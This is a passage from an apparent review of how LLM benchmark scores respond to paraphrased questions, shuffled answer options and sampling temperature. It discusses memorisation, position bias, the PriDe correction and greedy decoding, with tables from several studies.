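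For vocabulary, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms and listed every substitution. For grammar, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, and fixed rules then determined which changes were possible. For example, an active sentence could become passive only if it had a subject other than "it", a direct object, and a main verb other than "have". The program picked one of the permitted changes at random, and Llama made it. These rules make the method easier to audit than free paraphrasing, although a language model still writes the final text.

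| Benchmark | Average fall, synonyms | Average fall, grammar | Rank agreement, synonyms | Rank agreement, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, %) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The rank agreement is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of all model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A value of 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs keep their order.

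Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In their example, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation is "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of the theory. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes the wrong option "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing". A psychology student who knows the theory well might hesitate over "Ladder of necessities", while the grammar version keeps the original name. Kostić and colleagues instructed Llama to preserve technical terms, but it didn't do so here, and they report no human check of the rewordings.

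Eleven of the 23 models, from five developers, scored above 75% on the original MMLU questions, and each lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points when words were replaced with synonyms. Such similar losses also suggest that the synonyms spoiled or obscured roughly the same questions for every model. If the losses came from weaknesses in the individual models, they would probably vary more. Comparing which questions each model answered correctly only in the original wording would show whether the same questions were responsible.

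It may also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and the fall) but less on the other two benchmarks. A model that already scores close to guessing, such as Llama-3.2-1B at 25.7%, loses little when a question becomes unanswerable.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on their checked rewordings, about eight per question on GSM8K. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and the models had to write their own answers rather than choose an option. Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away.

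Results on individual questions were much less stable. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the wordings. The table gives some of the figures, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Right on original | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 3.1 |
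| GSM8K, Llama-3 8B | 77.8 | 71.4 | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, Qwen-3 0.6B | 58.9 | 55.4 | 38.0 | 23.3 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 17.2 |

The smallest model has the highest mismatch rate, 23.3%. On the two mathematics benchmarks, every mismatch is a change between right and wrong. On TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a mismatch can also be a change between a wrong answer and no attempt, so the rate overstates how often correctness changes.

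Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47% of paraphrase sets (a question with all its rewordings) contained conflicting results. Their summary figure for GPT-4.1 is 15%, but their detailed results imply a higher one. The model was right on 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions but on only 70.0% under every wording, so at least 24% of its sets must contain both a right and a wrong answer. They don't explain the difference. The share of sets with conflicting results also rises with the number of wordings, for the same reason that a worst-of-$k$ score falls.

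The average stays steady because questions flip in both directions. Let $a$ be accuracy on the original wording, $\ell$ the share of right answers that become wrong when the majority result replaces the original one, and $g$ the share of other answers that become right. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,g - a\,\ell.$$

Llama-3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 28.8% both before and after paraphrasing, although 48 of the 396 questions (12%) changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The model answered 114 questions correctly in the original wording and lost 24 of them (21.1%) after paraphrasing. It also gained 24 (8.5%) of the 282 it had not answered correctly before.

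A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers that can flip to right, so its gains offset its losses only if a much larger share of its wrong answers flip than of its right ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 94% of GSM8K questions. It lost 1.9% of those right answers, which lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, and corrected 22.4% of its wrong answers, which raised it by 1.3 points.

Lunardi and colleagues found similar results for multiple-choice questions. Depending on the benchmark, models gave more than one answer to an average of 15% to 30% of questions across six wordings. To measure the effect on scores, they drew a wording at random for every question, computed the benchmark score, and repeated this 1,000 times. With the original wording of MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored above the middle half of their 1,000 scores, five scored within it and one scored below it. Four of the five were probably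 the models that always chose the same option number, which rewording can't affect. So almost every model whose answers depended on the questions did worse when the wording changed.

Rankings barely changed, with $\tau$ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a drop of a few points in nearly every model's score can't reorder models that far apart. Two models a single point apart could still swap places, so the stable rankings are less reassuring for someone choosing between two good models.

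In some experiments, paraphrasing lowers accuracy only slightly or not at all. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that Gemma3-12B's accuracy on MMLU was 56.7% with the original wording, 55.5% with paraphrases of controlled types and 54.3% with uncontrolled paraphrases. The smaller Gemma3-4B scored slightly higher with both kinds of paraphrase than with the original wording.

Faghih and colleagues take a right answer on at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but often fails to retrieve it. A lucky guess is unlikely when the answer is an obscure name or a number. As a remedy, they had models write several paraphrases of each question before answering it, and tested this on SimpleQA. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but mostly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, so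 only about a tenth of the additional attempts were correct. GPT-4.1 did better, with right answers rising from 39.4% to 41.8% and hardly any more wrong ones.

### How much of the instability could be drift?

Even a low rate of drift can distort results substantially when each question has many rewordings. If 4% of rewordings change the correct answer, independently of each other, then $1 - 0.96^8$, or 28%, of questions with eight rewordings will have at least one bad rewording. Even a perfect model would not be scored "right on every wording" for any of those questions.

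GSM8K gives some reason to suspect this. It is an easy benchmark for current models, yet all 13 lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on it. Human judges also disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of its pairs, the highest rate of the four benchmarks. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped surprisingly little, which would happen if some paraphrased questions no longer matched the answer key. Qwen-3 32B was right under every wording on 67.9% of GSM8K questions without long reasoning and 71.1% with it. On the much harder MATH-500, the figure rose from 76.7% to 93.6%.

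Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a second judge, keeping only rewordings that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is, which holds for the weaker models. For the strongest ones, though, a third to a half of the mismatches disappeared. The average number of rewordings also fell, from 8.4 to 7.3, which may have contributed.

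However, drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Under the stricter filter, models were still right on at least one wording of a question far more often than on every wording. On MATH-500, people disagreed with the checks on 5.4% of pairs, while GPT-4.1 was right on 94.4% of the questions in their original wording and on 84.6% under every wording. This drop is only about 10 points, so many of the disputed rewordings probably left the answer unchanged. Testers have to check rewordings more carefully for better models, because as a model makes fewer errors of its own, faulty rewordings cause a larger share of its apparent errors.

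### Does a fall show that the model memorised the test?

Benchmark questions are public, so copies can end up in models' training data. A model that recalls a question's exact text may do well on the original and worse on a paraphrase, so several researchers test for memorisation by rewording questions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models did worse on grade-school science questions when the questions were paraphrased, and suggested memorisation or brittleness as the cause.

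Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version, which described the main subject instead of naming it. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Reddy and Karmakar interpret the decline as a sign that the models rely on familiar text. Accuracy on the indirect versions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points in each, and they describe both subjects as heavily contaminated.

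The evidence doesn't support much of this. With 100 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 5 points. GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points under paraphrase, perhaps because it had written the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29% on the originals, close to guessing, which suggests a fault in how its answers were extracted. Reddy and Karmakar's web search for MMLU questions found the most copies in science and mathematics (18.1%) and fewer in professional subjects such as law (12.7%) and in the humanities (10.3%), yet accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points. Legal questions tend to be long and detailed, so a paraphrase has more chances to lose an important detail, and nobody checked whether these did.

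Lunardi and colleagues also suggest memorisation, but only as a conjecture. Older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, tended to have more models that did better on the original wording than on the paraphrases. The correlation across six benchmarks was −0.33 and not statistically significant.

Faghih and colleagues argue against attributing such falls to memorisation, because models also succeed on paraphrases after failing on the original. This shows that memorisation can't be the only cause of flips, but a model could be sensitive to wording in both directions and also have memorised some questions. Memorisation would then make losses outnumber gains, but so would paraphrases that are harder to understand or that change the question's meaning.

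Three comparisons can help separate these explanations:

| Cause of the fall | Models that never saw the test | People who answer the reworded question | Strong models' new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording | Do not fall | Reach the answer in the key | Vary |
| Harder wording | Fall too | Reach the answer in the key, perhaps with more effort | Vary |
| Meaning drift | Fall too | Reach a different answer | Often agree with each other |

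The last column takes the least work to check. In the example above, good models would all answer 3, but the answer in the key is 4. A tester can collect the rewordings on which strong models agree with each other but not with the key, and have a person read only those. Strong models sometimes share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the key is wrong.

Finding a model that never saw the test is harder. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, solved this by making their own pairs. They took ten models that three detection methods had found clean on five benchmarks, then trained copies on the test questions. This gives four scores to compare, illustrated here with invented numbers.

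| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| Trained on the test | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

The clean model can't have memorised the test, so its 3-point fall comes from harder wording or drift. If the rewording is equally hard for both models, the other 12 points of the trained copy's fall come from recall that depended on the exact text. The trained copy still beats the clean model by 13 points on the reworded test, so some of the advantage from training on the test remains after rewording. A tester who had only the bottom row would see a 15-point fall but couldn't tell how much of it came from recall.

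Sun and colleagues made the comparison question by question, since two equal scores can come from different questions. Let $r_i$ and $r'_i$ be 1 if the clean model is right on the original and reworded versions of question $i$, and 0 if not, and let $c'_i$ be the same for the trained copy on the reworded version. They define

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i \neq r'_i], \qquad \text{resistance} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r'_i \neq c'_i],$$

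where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. High fidelity means that the rewording leaves the clean model's results alone, and high resistance means that training on the original test gives no advantage on the new one. Low fidelity isn't proof of a bad rewording, though. The flips that Faghih and colleagues found would lower it even if every rewording were perfect.

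Researchers tried 20 ways of altering benchmark questions, including synonyms, changes of grammar, translation and shuffled options. None made all five benchmarks significantly more resistant to contamination than leaving the questions unchanged. So paraphrasing a leaked test doesn't reliably remove the benefit of having seen it, and a model that scores just as well on paraphrased questions may still have memorised the answers.

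*LogitTrace* (2025) also describes a model that solved a problem in its original form, after rephrasing, and even when it was reduced to a few keywords, which looks much more like recall than reasoning. Training data can also contain reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. When they trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points, as much as with exact copies. It rose equally on the half they had held back.

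## What does reordering the answer options reveal?

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question takes only a simple program and doesn't change their wording. Except in a few kinds of question, it therefore can't cause the changes in meaning that make paraphrases hard to interpret. Evaluators use four main procedures.

| Procedure | Orders, 4 options | Orders, 10 options | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
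| One random shuffle | 1 | 1 | Each option's text moves to a random place |
| Rotations | 4 | 10 | The texts move along one place at a time until each has stood in every place |
| All permutations | 24 | 3,628,800 | The texts appear in every possible order |
| Label swap | up to 24 | up to 3,628,800 | The texts stay in place and the letters in front of them change |

Rotation is the usual compromise for a four-option question, because it puts each option's text in every position once using only four of the 24 possible orders. It can miss some changes in the model's answer, since a model may give the same answer under all four rotations and a different one under another order.

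Only the label swap can separate position bias (choosing an option because of its position) from label bias (choosing it because of its letter). In the other three procedures, the first option is always A, so a model that favours it may have either bias. Suppose the options of the question about Earth's atmosphere read "C. Oxygen, A. Nitrogen, D. Carbon dioxide, B. Argon". A model that favours the first position will choose oxygen, and one that favours the letter A will choose nitrogen. A model might also choose nitrogen because that is the correct answer, so the tester needs many questions in which letters and positions vary independently. *ABCD* (2026) avoids this problem by building questions out of random words, so any steady preference must come from something other than the content.

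### A model that picks A when it doesn't know

Two hypothetical models each reliably answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. On the rest, one always picks A and the other picks at random.

| Result | Picks A | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct answers spread evenly | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, every correct answer at A | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy, every correct answer at D | 60% | 70% |
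| Questions that switch between right and wrong after one random shuffle | 15% | 15% |
| Right in all four rotations | 60% | 60.2% |
| Chosen text changes across the rotations | 40% | 39.4% |

The 70% accuracy consists of the 60% of questions both models can answer plus a quarter of the remaining 40%. A single shuffle doesn't distinguish the models, because both still score about 70% and each loses as many right answers as it gains. Moving all the correct answers to one position reveals the difference between them.

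An uneven answer key therefore rewards a biased model. A language model that writes a test can easily produce such a key. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) checks for this by recording where ten models put the correct answers in questions they write.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that a common measure of bias mixes two things. Ask every question in all its rotations, and let $f$ be the share of answers that fall on each letter. The standard deviation of those shares is

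$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{SD}(g),$$

where FL, the flip rate, is the share of questions on which the chosen text changes, and $g$ is the share of answers on each letter among those questions alone. The equation holds because a model that sticks to one text chooses each letter exactly once as that text moves round, so stable questions can't make the shares uneven. For the model that picks A, FL is 0.40 and SD($g$) is 0.43, which gives 0.17. The guesser has almost the same flip rate, but its guesses spread evenly over the letters, so its score is about 0.

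Real models behave in both ways. When Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, it answered A in every rotation of the options, and so chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. A was correct in the original order, so a test using only that order would have suggested that the model knew the answer.

### Questions that can't be shuffled safely

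Reordering can break options that refer to others. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of the list, and "Both A and B" changes meaning when A and B label different answers. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, read through three MMLU subjects and rewrote such questions by hand. A tester can also leave these questions out or replace the letters with the answers themselves, for instance by changing "Both A and B" to "Both nitrogen and argon".

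Shuffling numbers that are in order, such as changing 0, 1, 2, 3 to 2, 0, 3, 1, doesn't change the correct answer, but it makes the list harder to read. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that over 95% of MMLU originally had its options in a logical order. They also cite research on test design that recommends such an order for people, because a random order may be an unnecessary obstacle for weaker students. Part of any fall in accuracy after shuffling may therefore come from the question being slightly harder. Reversing the list avoids this, since 3, 2, 1, 0 is still in order, but it swaps A with D and B with C, so it can't reveal an equal bias toward A and D.

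### The early experiments

Most of the large effects in this literature were measured on models from 2023 and 2024. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. In one test, they moved every correct MMLU answer to the same position. The table gives three models' accuracy in percent.

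| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer was moved to option A, Llama-30B outscored GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had led by 14 points in the original order. The models were biased toward different letters, even within one family trained on the same data, so no single arrangement is fair to all of them.

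To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could label an option in any position, but it fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. They concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

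That seems right for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the general claim is less certain. Without letters, considerable bias remained in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, and bias rose slightly in two Llama 2 models on two of the benchmarks. Removing the letters also forced Zheng and colleagues to score the open models differently, by the likelihood of each option's full text, which could change the result. Alzahrani and colleagues tried to separate the two biases by shuffling on 11 models, but the change in bias varied so much between models that they called the test inconclusive.

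Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported much larger effects, with gaps of about 13 to 85 points. They used the right answers to choose one order to make the model succeed and another to make it fail, and the gap is the difference between the two scores. A random shuffle would change a score much less than choosing the best and worst cases this way. In the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on CommonsenseQA in the original order, 71.7% with the least favourable orders and 94.6% with the most favourable. Both invented models above would show a gap of about 40 points on this measure, even though one of them has no preference for any position.

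They think order matters when a model is unsure which of two or three options is right. For example, both GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT had trouble with a question about what most items in shops are, even on sale, where the options included "overpriced" and "expensive". A person might hesitate too, so some order effects point to a bad question. Ok and colleagues later found more evidence for the link with uncertainty when they tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. Answers changed mainly on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. More accurate models also changed their answers much less often (a correlation of −0.95).

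Gupta and colleagues shuffled MMLU twice for ten open models and counted only the questions each model got right both before and after a shuffle. Llama-3-70B-Instruct went from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%. They present this as a drop in accuracy, but the second figure can't be higher than the first, because it adds a condition. Lucky guessing alone would produce most of the drop. If a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, the expected drop is

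$$\frac{1 - a}{4},$$

where $a$ is its original accuracy. That gives 4.9 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose score fell by 5.0, and 12.1 for Gemma, whose score fell by 13.7. For all ten models, the formula accounts for about three quarters of the drop or more. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary MMLU scores include luck, but weak evidence that models prefer certain positions.

Alzahrani and colleagues report that small changes, including unusual option symbols and other scoring methods, can move a model by up to eight places on a leaderboard. When they only shuffled the options, on the three subjects they had checked by hand, Yi-6B moved the most, from third to ninth of 11 models, as its accuracy fell from 41.3% to 33.0%. These subjects have about 100 questions each, so the standard error of each model's accuracy is nearly 3 points. Many of the models were within a few points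 of each other, so some of the changes in rank are probably noise.

### How PriDe removes a preference for a letter

Averaging a model's probabilities over all the rotations of a question cancels its preference for letters, but it takes $n$ runs per question. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability the model gives to a letter is the product of a fixed preference for that letter, called the prior, and a judgement of the text beside it:

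$$P_{\text{observed}}(d \mid I) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d) \times P_{\text{text}}(o_{I,d}).$$

Here $d$ is a letter, $I$ is an order of the options, and $o_{I,d}$ is the text beside $d$ in that order. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run each in all its rotations.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every text has stood beside every letter once, so the texts add the same amount to each letter's average, and only the prior makes the averages differ.
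3. Turn the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1. This is the prior for one question.
4. Average the priors over the sample.
5. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

Suppose a question has two options, nitrogen and oxygen. Based on the option texts alone, the model would give nitrogen 0.6 and oxygen 0.4, but it also favours the letter A over B by 0.7 to 0.3.

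| Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, with oxygen at A and nitrogen at B | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Observed, with nitrogen at A and oxygen at B | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Prior (the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First row divided by the prior and rescaled | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the first order the model wrongly chooses oxygen, and after the correction it chooses nitrogen. The method doesn't require an answer key, and for four-option questions with a 5% sample it takes about 1.15 runs per question instead of 4. Because A always comes first in these runs, the prior combines label bias and position bias. That is enough to correct a score, but not to tell which bias is responsible.

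The correction is exact here because the model was built to fit the assumption. Real models fit it only partly, as Ok and colleagues found when they compared PriDe with another method. That method asks each question with the options in their given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option's text, and picks the text with the highest product. The table gives averages for questions with at least three options.

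| Correction | Accuracy gap between best and worst position of the right answer | Pairs of models that change rank with the order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with one wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

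PriDe reduces the model's bias towards particular option letters, but it hardly affects how often the answers change and does not make the rankings more stable. The reversal method reduces the number of changing answers by about a third, but many of the answers it stabilises are wrong.

### How much of the effect is left?

Reordering the options now has little effect on the best models' scores on English exam questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before shuffling and 98.7% after, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on only five questions.

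Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also kept nearly the same accuracy, but they changed their answers on 25% to 30% of the questions. None of the models chose some letters significantly more often than others, which is evidence that these changes are random and not driven by position. Ku infers this from the even balance of gains and losses, but the balance doesn't show it, since the invented model that always picks A has it too.

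A model that gives varying answers to the same text will also seem sensitive to option order. To check for this, Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four orders, and asked one of those orders twice.

| Model | Answer changes when the same order is repeated | Answer changes between two orders | Answer changes somewhere in the four orders |
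|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Compared with asking the same question again, changing the option order alters about 4 points more of GPT-6 Luna's answers, and it adds nothing measurable for the other two models. From the last column alone, order would appear to affect a third of GPT-6 Luna's answers. *Maya a1* (2026) also reports low figures for an open model, Gemma 4 31B, which changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items across all rotations in three small, easy classification sets.

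The effect is larger in languages other than English. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures it by moving every correct MMLU answer to each position in turn, in English and four other languages. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions. The models answered without their extended reasoning modes, and in every column but the first, the prompt told them to think step by step.

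| Model | English, direct answer | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues used 1,425 questions for each of the other languages, which is enough to rule out chance for gaps of 20 or 30 points but not for gaps of about 2. They don't explain GPT-5.2's result in Chinese. They conclude that larger models have less position bias, which holds when comparing the smallest and largest models thinking step by step. The pattern is weak when models answer directly, where the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a gap of 12.1 points and the 8-billion-parameter one had a gap of 6.6. Worked examples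 in the prompt can also bring the bias back. Five examples with direct answers raised the gap to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

They also describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to option-order bias. That fits Ku's results, but they tested the claim only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4, and V4 had little bias to remove.

Stable answers don't show that a model has understood the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions. With the correct option moved through all four positions, their average accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy in the original order. A model can find the right option in any position if that option is recognisable from its content alone, for example because it is the most carefully worded.

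### Where option order matters in use

Many people ask a model to choose from a list, though few send it exam questions with lettered options. An employer might ask which of five applicants to interview, and a shopper which of several laptops to buy. The order of such lists is often not random. Suppose a model picks the best applicant on merit 80% of the time and the first one listed the other 20%. If all five are equally likely to be the best and the employer lists them alphabetically, the first has a 36% chance of being picked and each of the others 16%. This bias would average out in a benchmark whose correct answers are spread evenly across positions, but alphabetical lists would consistently favor applicants whose names come early in the alphabet.

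Reasoning removes position bias on exam questions, but it may not do so for choices that have no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on economic choices. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first raised the estimated position bias, where 0 means none, from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 it changed from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. This may be because a model can work out the answer to an exam question, while reasoning may not settle a choice between two reasonable gambles. These models are small, and larger ones may do better. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which randomises the order of five policy options, Claude chose the first position 22.1% of the time in escalation scenarios, against the 20% expected without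 bias. With 29,580 answers, this preference is small but clearly more than chance.

The order can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the answer options, one of which was "unknown", in questions about social bias. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% of the time elsewhere. Any single rotation gave an average within 0.21 points of the right one, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions.

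Model judges, which developers use to decide which of two responses is better, make the same kind of choice thousands of times. Zheng and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which GPT-4 as a judge favoured the response shown first. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and a judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons. A chatbot whose responses always come first will win 65% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the problem, because a judge that picks a different response after the swap has chosen the same position twice. The developer can count that comparison as a tie. Ideally, the developer should also repeat the comparison in the same order, since the judge's choice may also change by chance. Judges that score one response at a time can have a similar bias, because they choose a score from a list of descriptions. *Am I More Pointwise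 or Pairwise?* (2026) tests six open models for this bias.

Search tools that give a model several documents to answer from must also put them in some order. Li and colleagues placed the one document that contained the answer at five different points among 20. Depending on the language, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 1.2 to 2.7 points across these positions, and Qwen3-1.7B's by 6.7 to 9.8. Most models did best with the document near the beginning or end, while in multiple-choice questions they usually did best with the right answer first. A model's bias in one of these settings therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias in the other.

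Open-ended requests have no answer options to reorder. If someone asks which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere without listing any gases, the model has to produce "nitrogen" itself. A strong preference for the letter A does no harm there, and a model that answers correctly in every rotation of the options may still fail when the person words the question differently. The closest case is a request that names its own alternatives, such as "Should I rent or buy?", which a tester can change to "Should I buy or rent?".

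## What does resampling at a chosen temperature measure?

Resampling means running the same input again to draw a new answer. It measures only the variation between runs of the same input, such as the changes in GPT-6 Luna's answers when Ok and colleagues repeated the same questions. A model that gives the same answer every time it is resampled can still change its answer when someone rewords the question.

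Before each draw, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write the probability of token $i$ as

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}},$$

where $y_i$ is the token's score, $N$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model is about to name the main gas in Earth's atmosphere and only three tokens are possible: nitrogen with a score of 2, oxygen with 1 and argon with 0. At $T = 1$, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so nitrogen has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%. At $T = 0.5$, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation.

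| Temperature | Nitrogen | Oxygen | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A lower temperature makes the most likely token more probable but never changes which token is most likely. The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so the software uses greedy decoding instead, which takes the most likely token.

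### One temperature or several

Evaluators run two different experiments with temperature, and it is easy to confuse them.

In one, the tester fixes the temperature and runs the same input many times, usually with a different seed (the number that starts the random number generator) each time. The share of right answers estimates a user's chance of getting a right answer at that temperature. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) notes that even a single run gives an unbiased estimate of this chance $p$, but with a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. For the nitrogen question at $T = 1$, the standard error is 47 percentage points after one run and about 11 after 20.

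In the other experiment, the tester changes the temperature and compares the results. This helps a developer choose a setting, but it doesn't measure the randomness that any one user sees. If a tester runs the nitrogen question 50 times at $T = 1$ and 50 times at $T = 0.5$, about 77% of the 100 answers will be right, but no user at either setting has a 77% chance of a right answer. The pooled figure would describe real use only if half of the requests ran at each temperature.

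### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding makes a model look certain when it isn't. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on half of a test's questions and 0.45 on the other half, with the remaining probability on a single wrong answer. At $T = 1$ it gets about 50% of the test right, and its answer to any question can change from one run to the next. With greedy decoding it also scores 50%, but it gets the first half right every time and the second half wrong every time.

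Researchers who study rewording often accept this to remove the randomness of the run, but greedy decoding removes only part of it. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Model and task | Right in a typical (median) run | Right in all 10 runs | Right in at least one run | Same answer in all 10 runs | Same text in all 10 runs |
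|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 46.0 |
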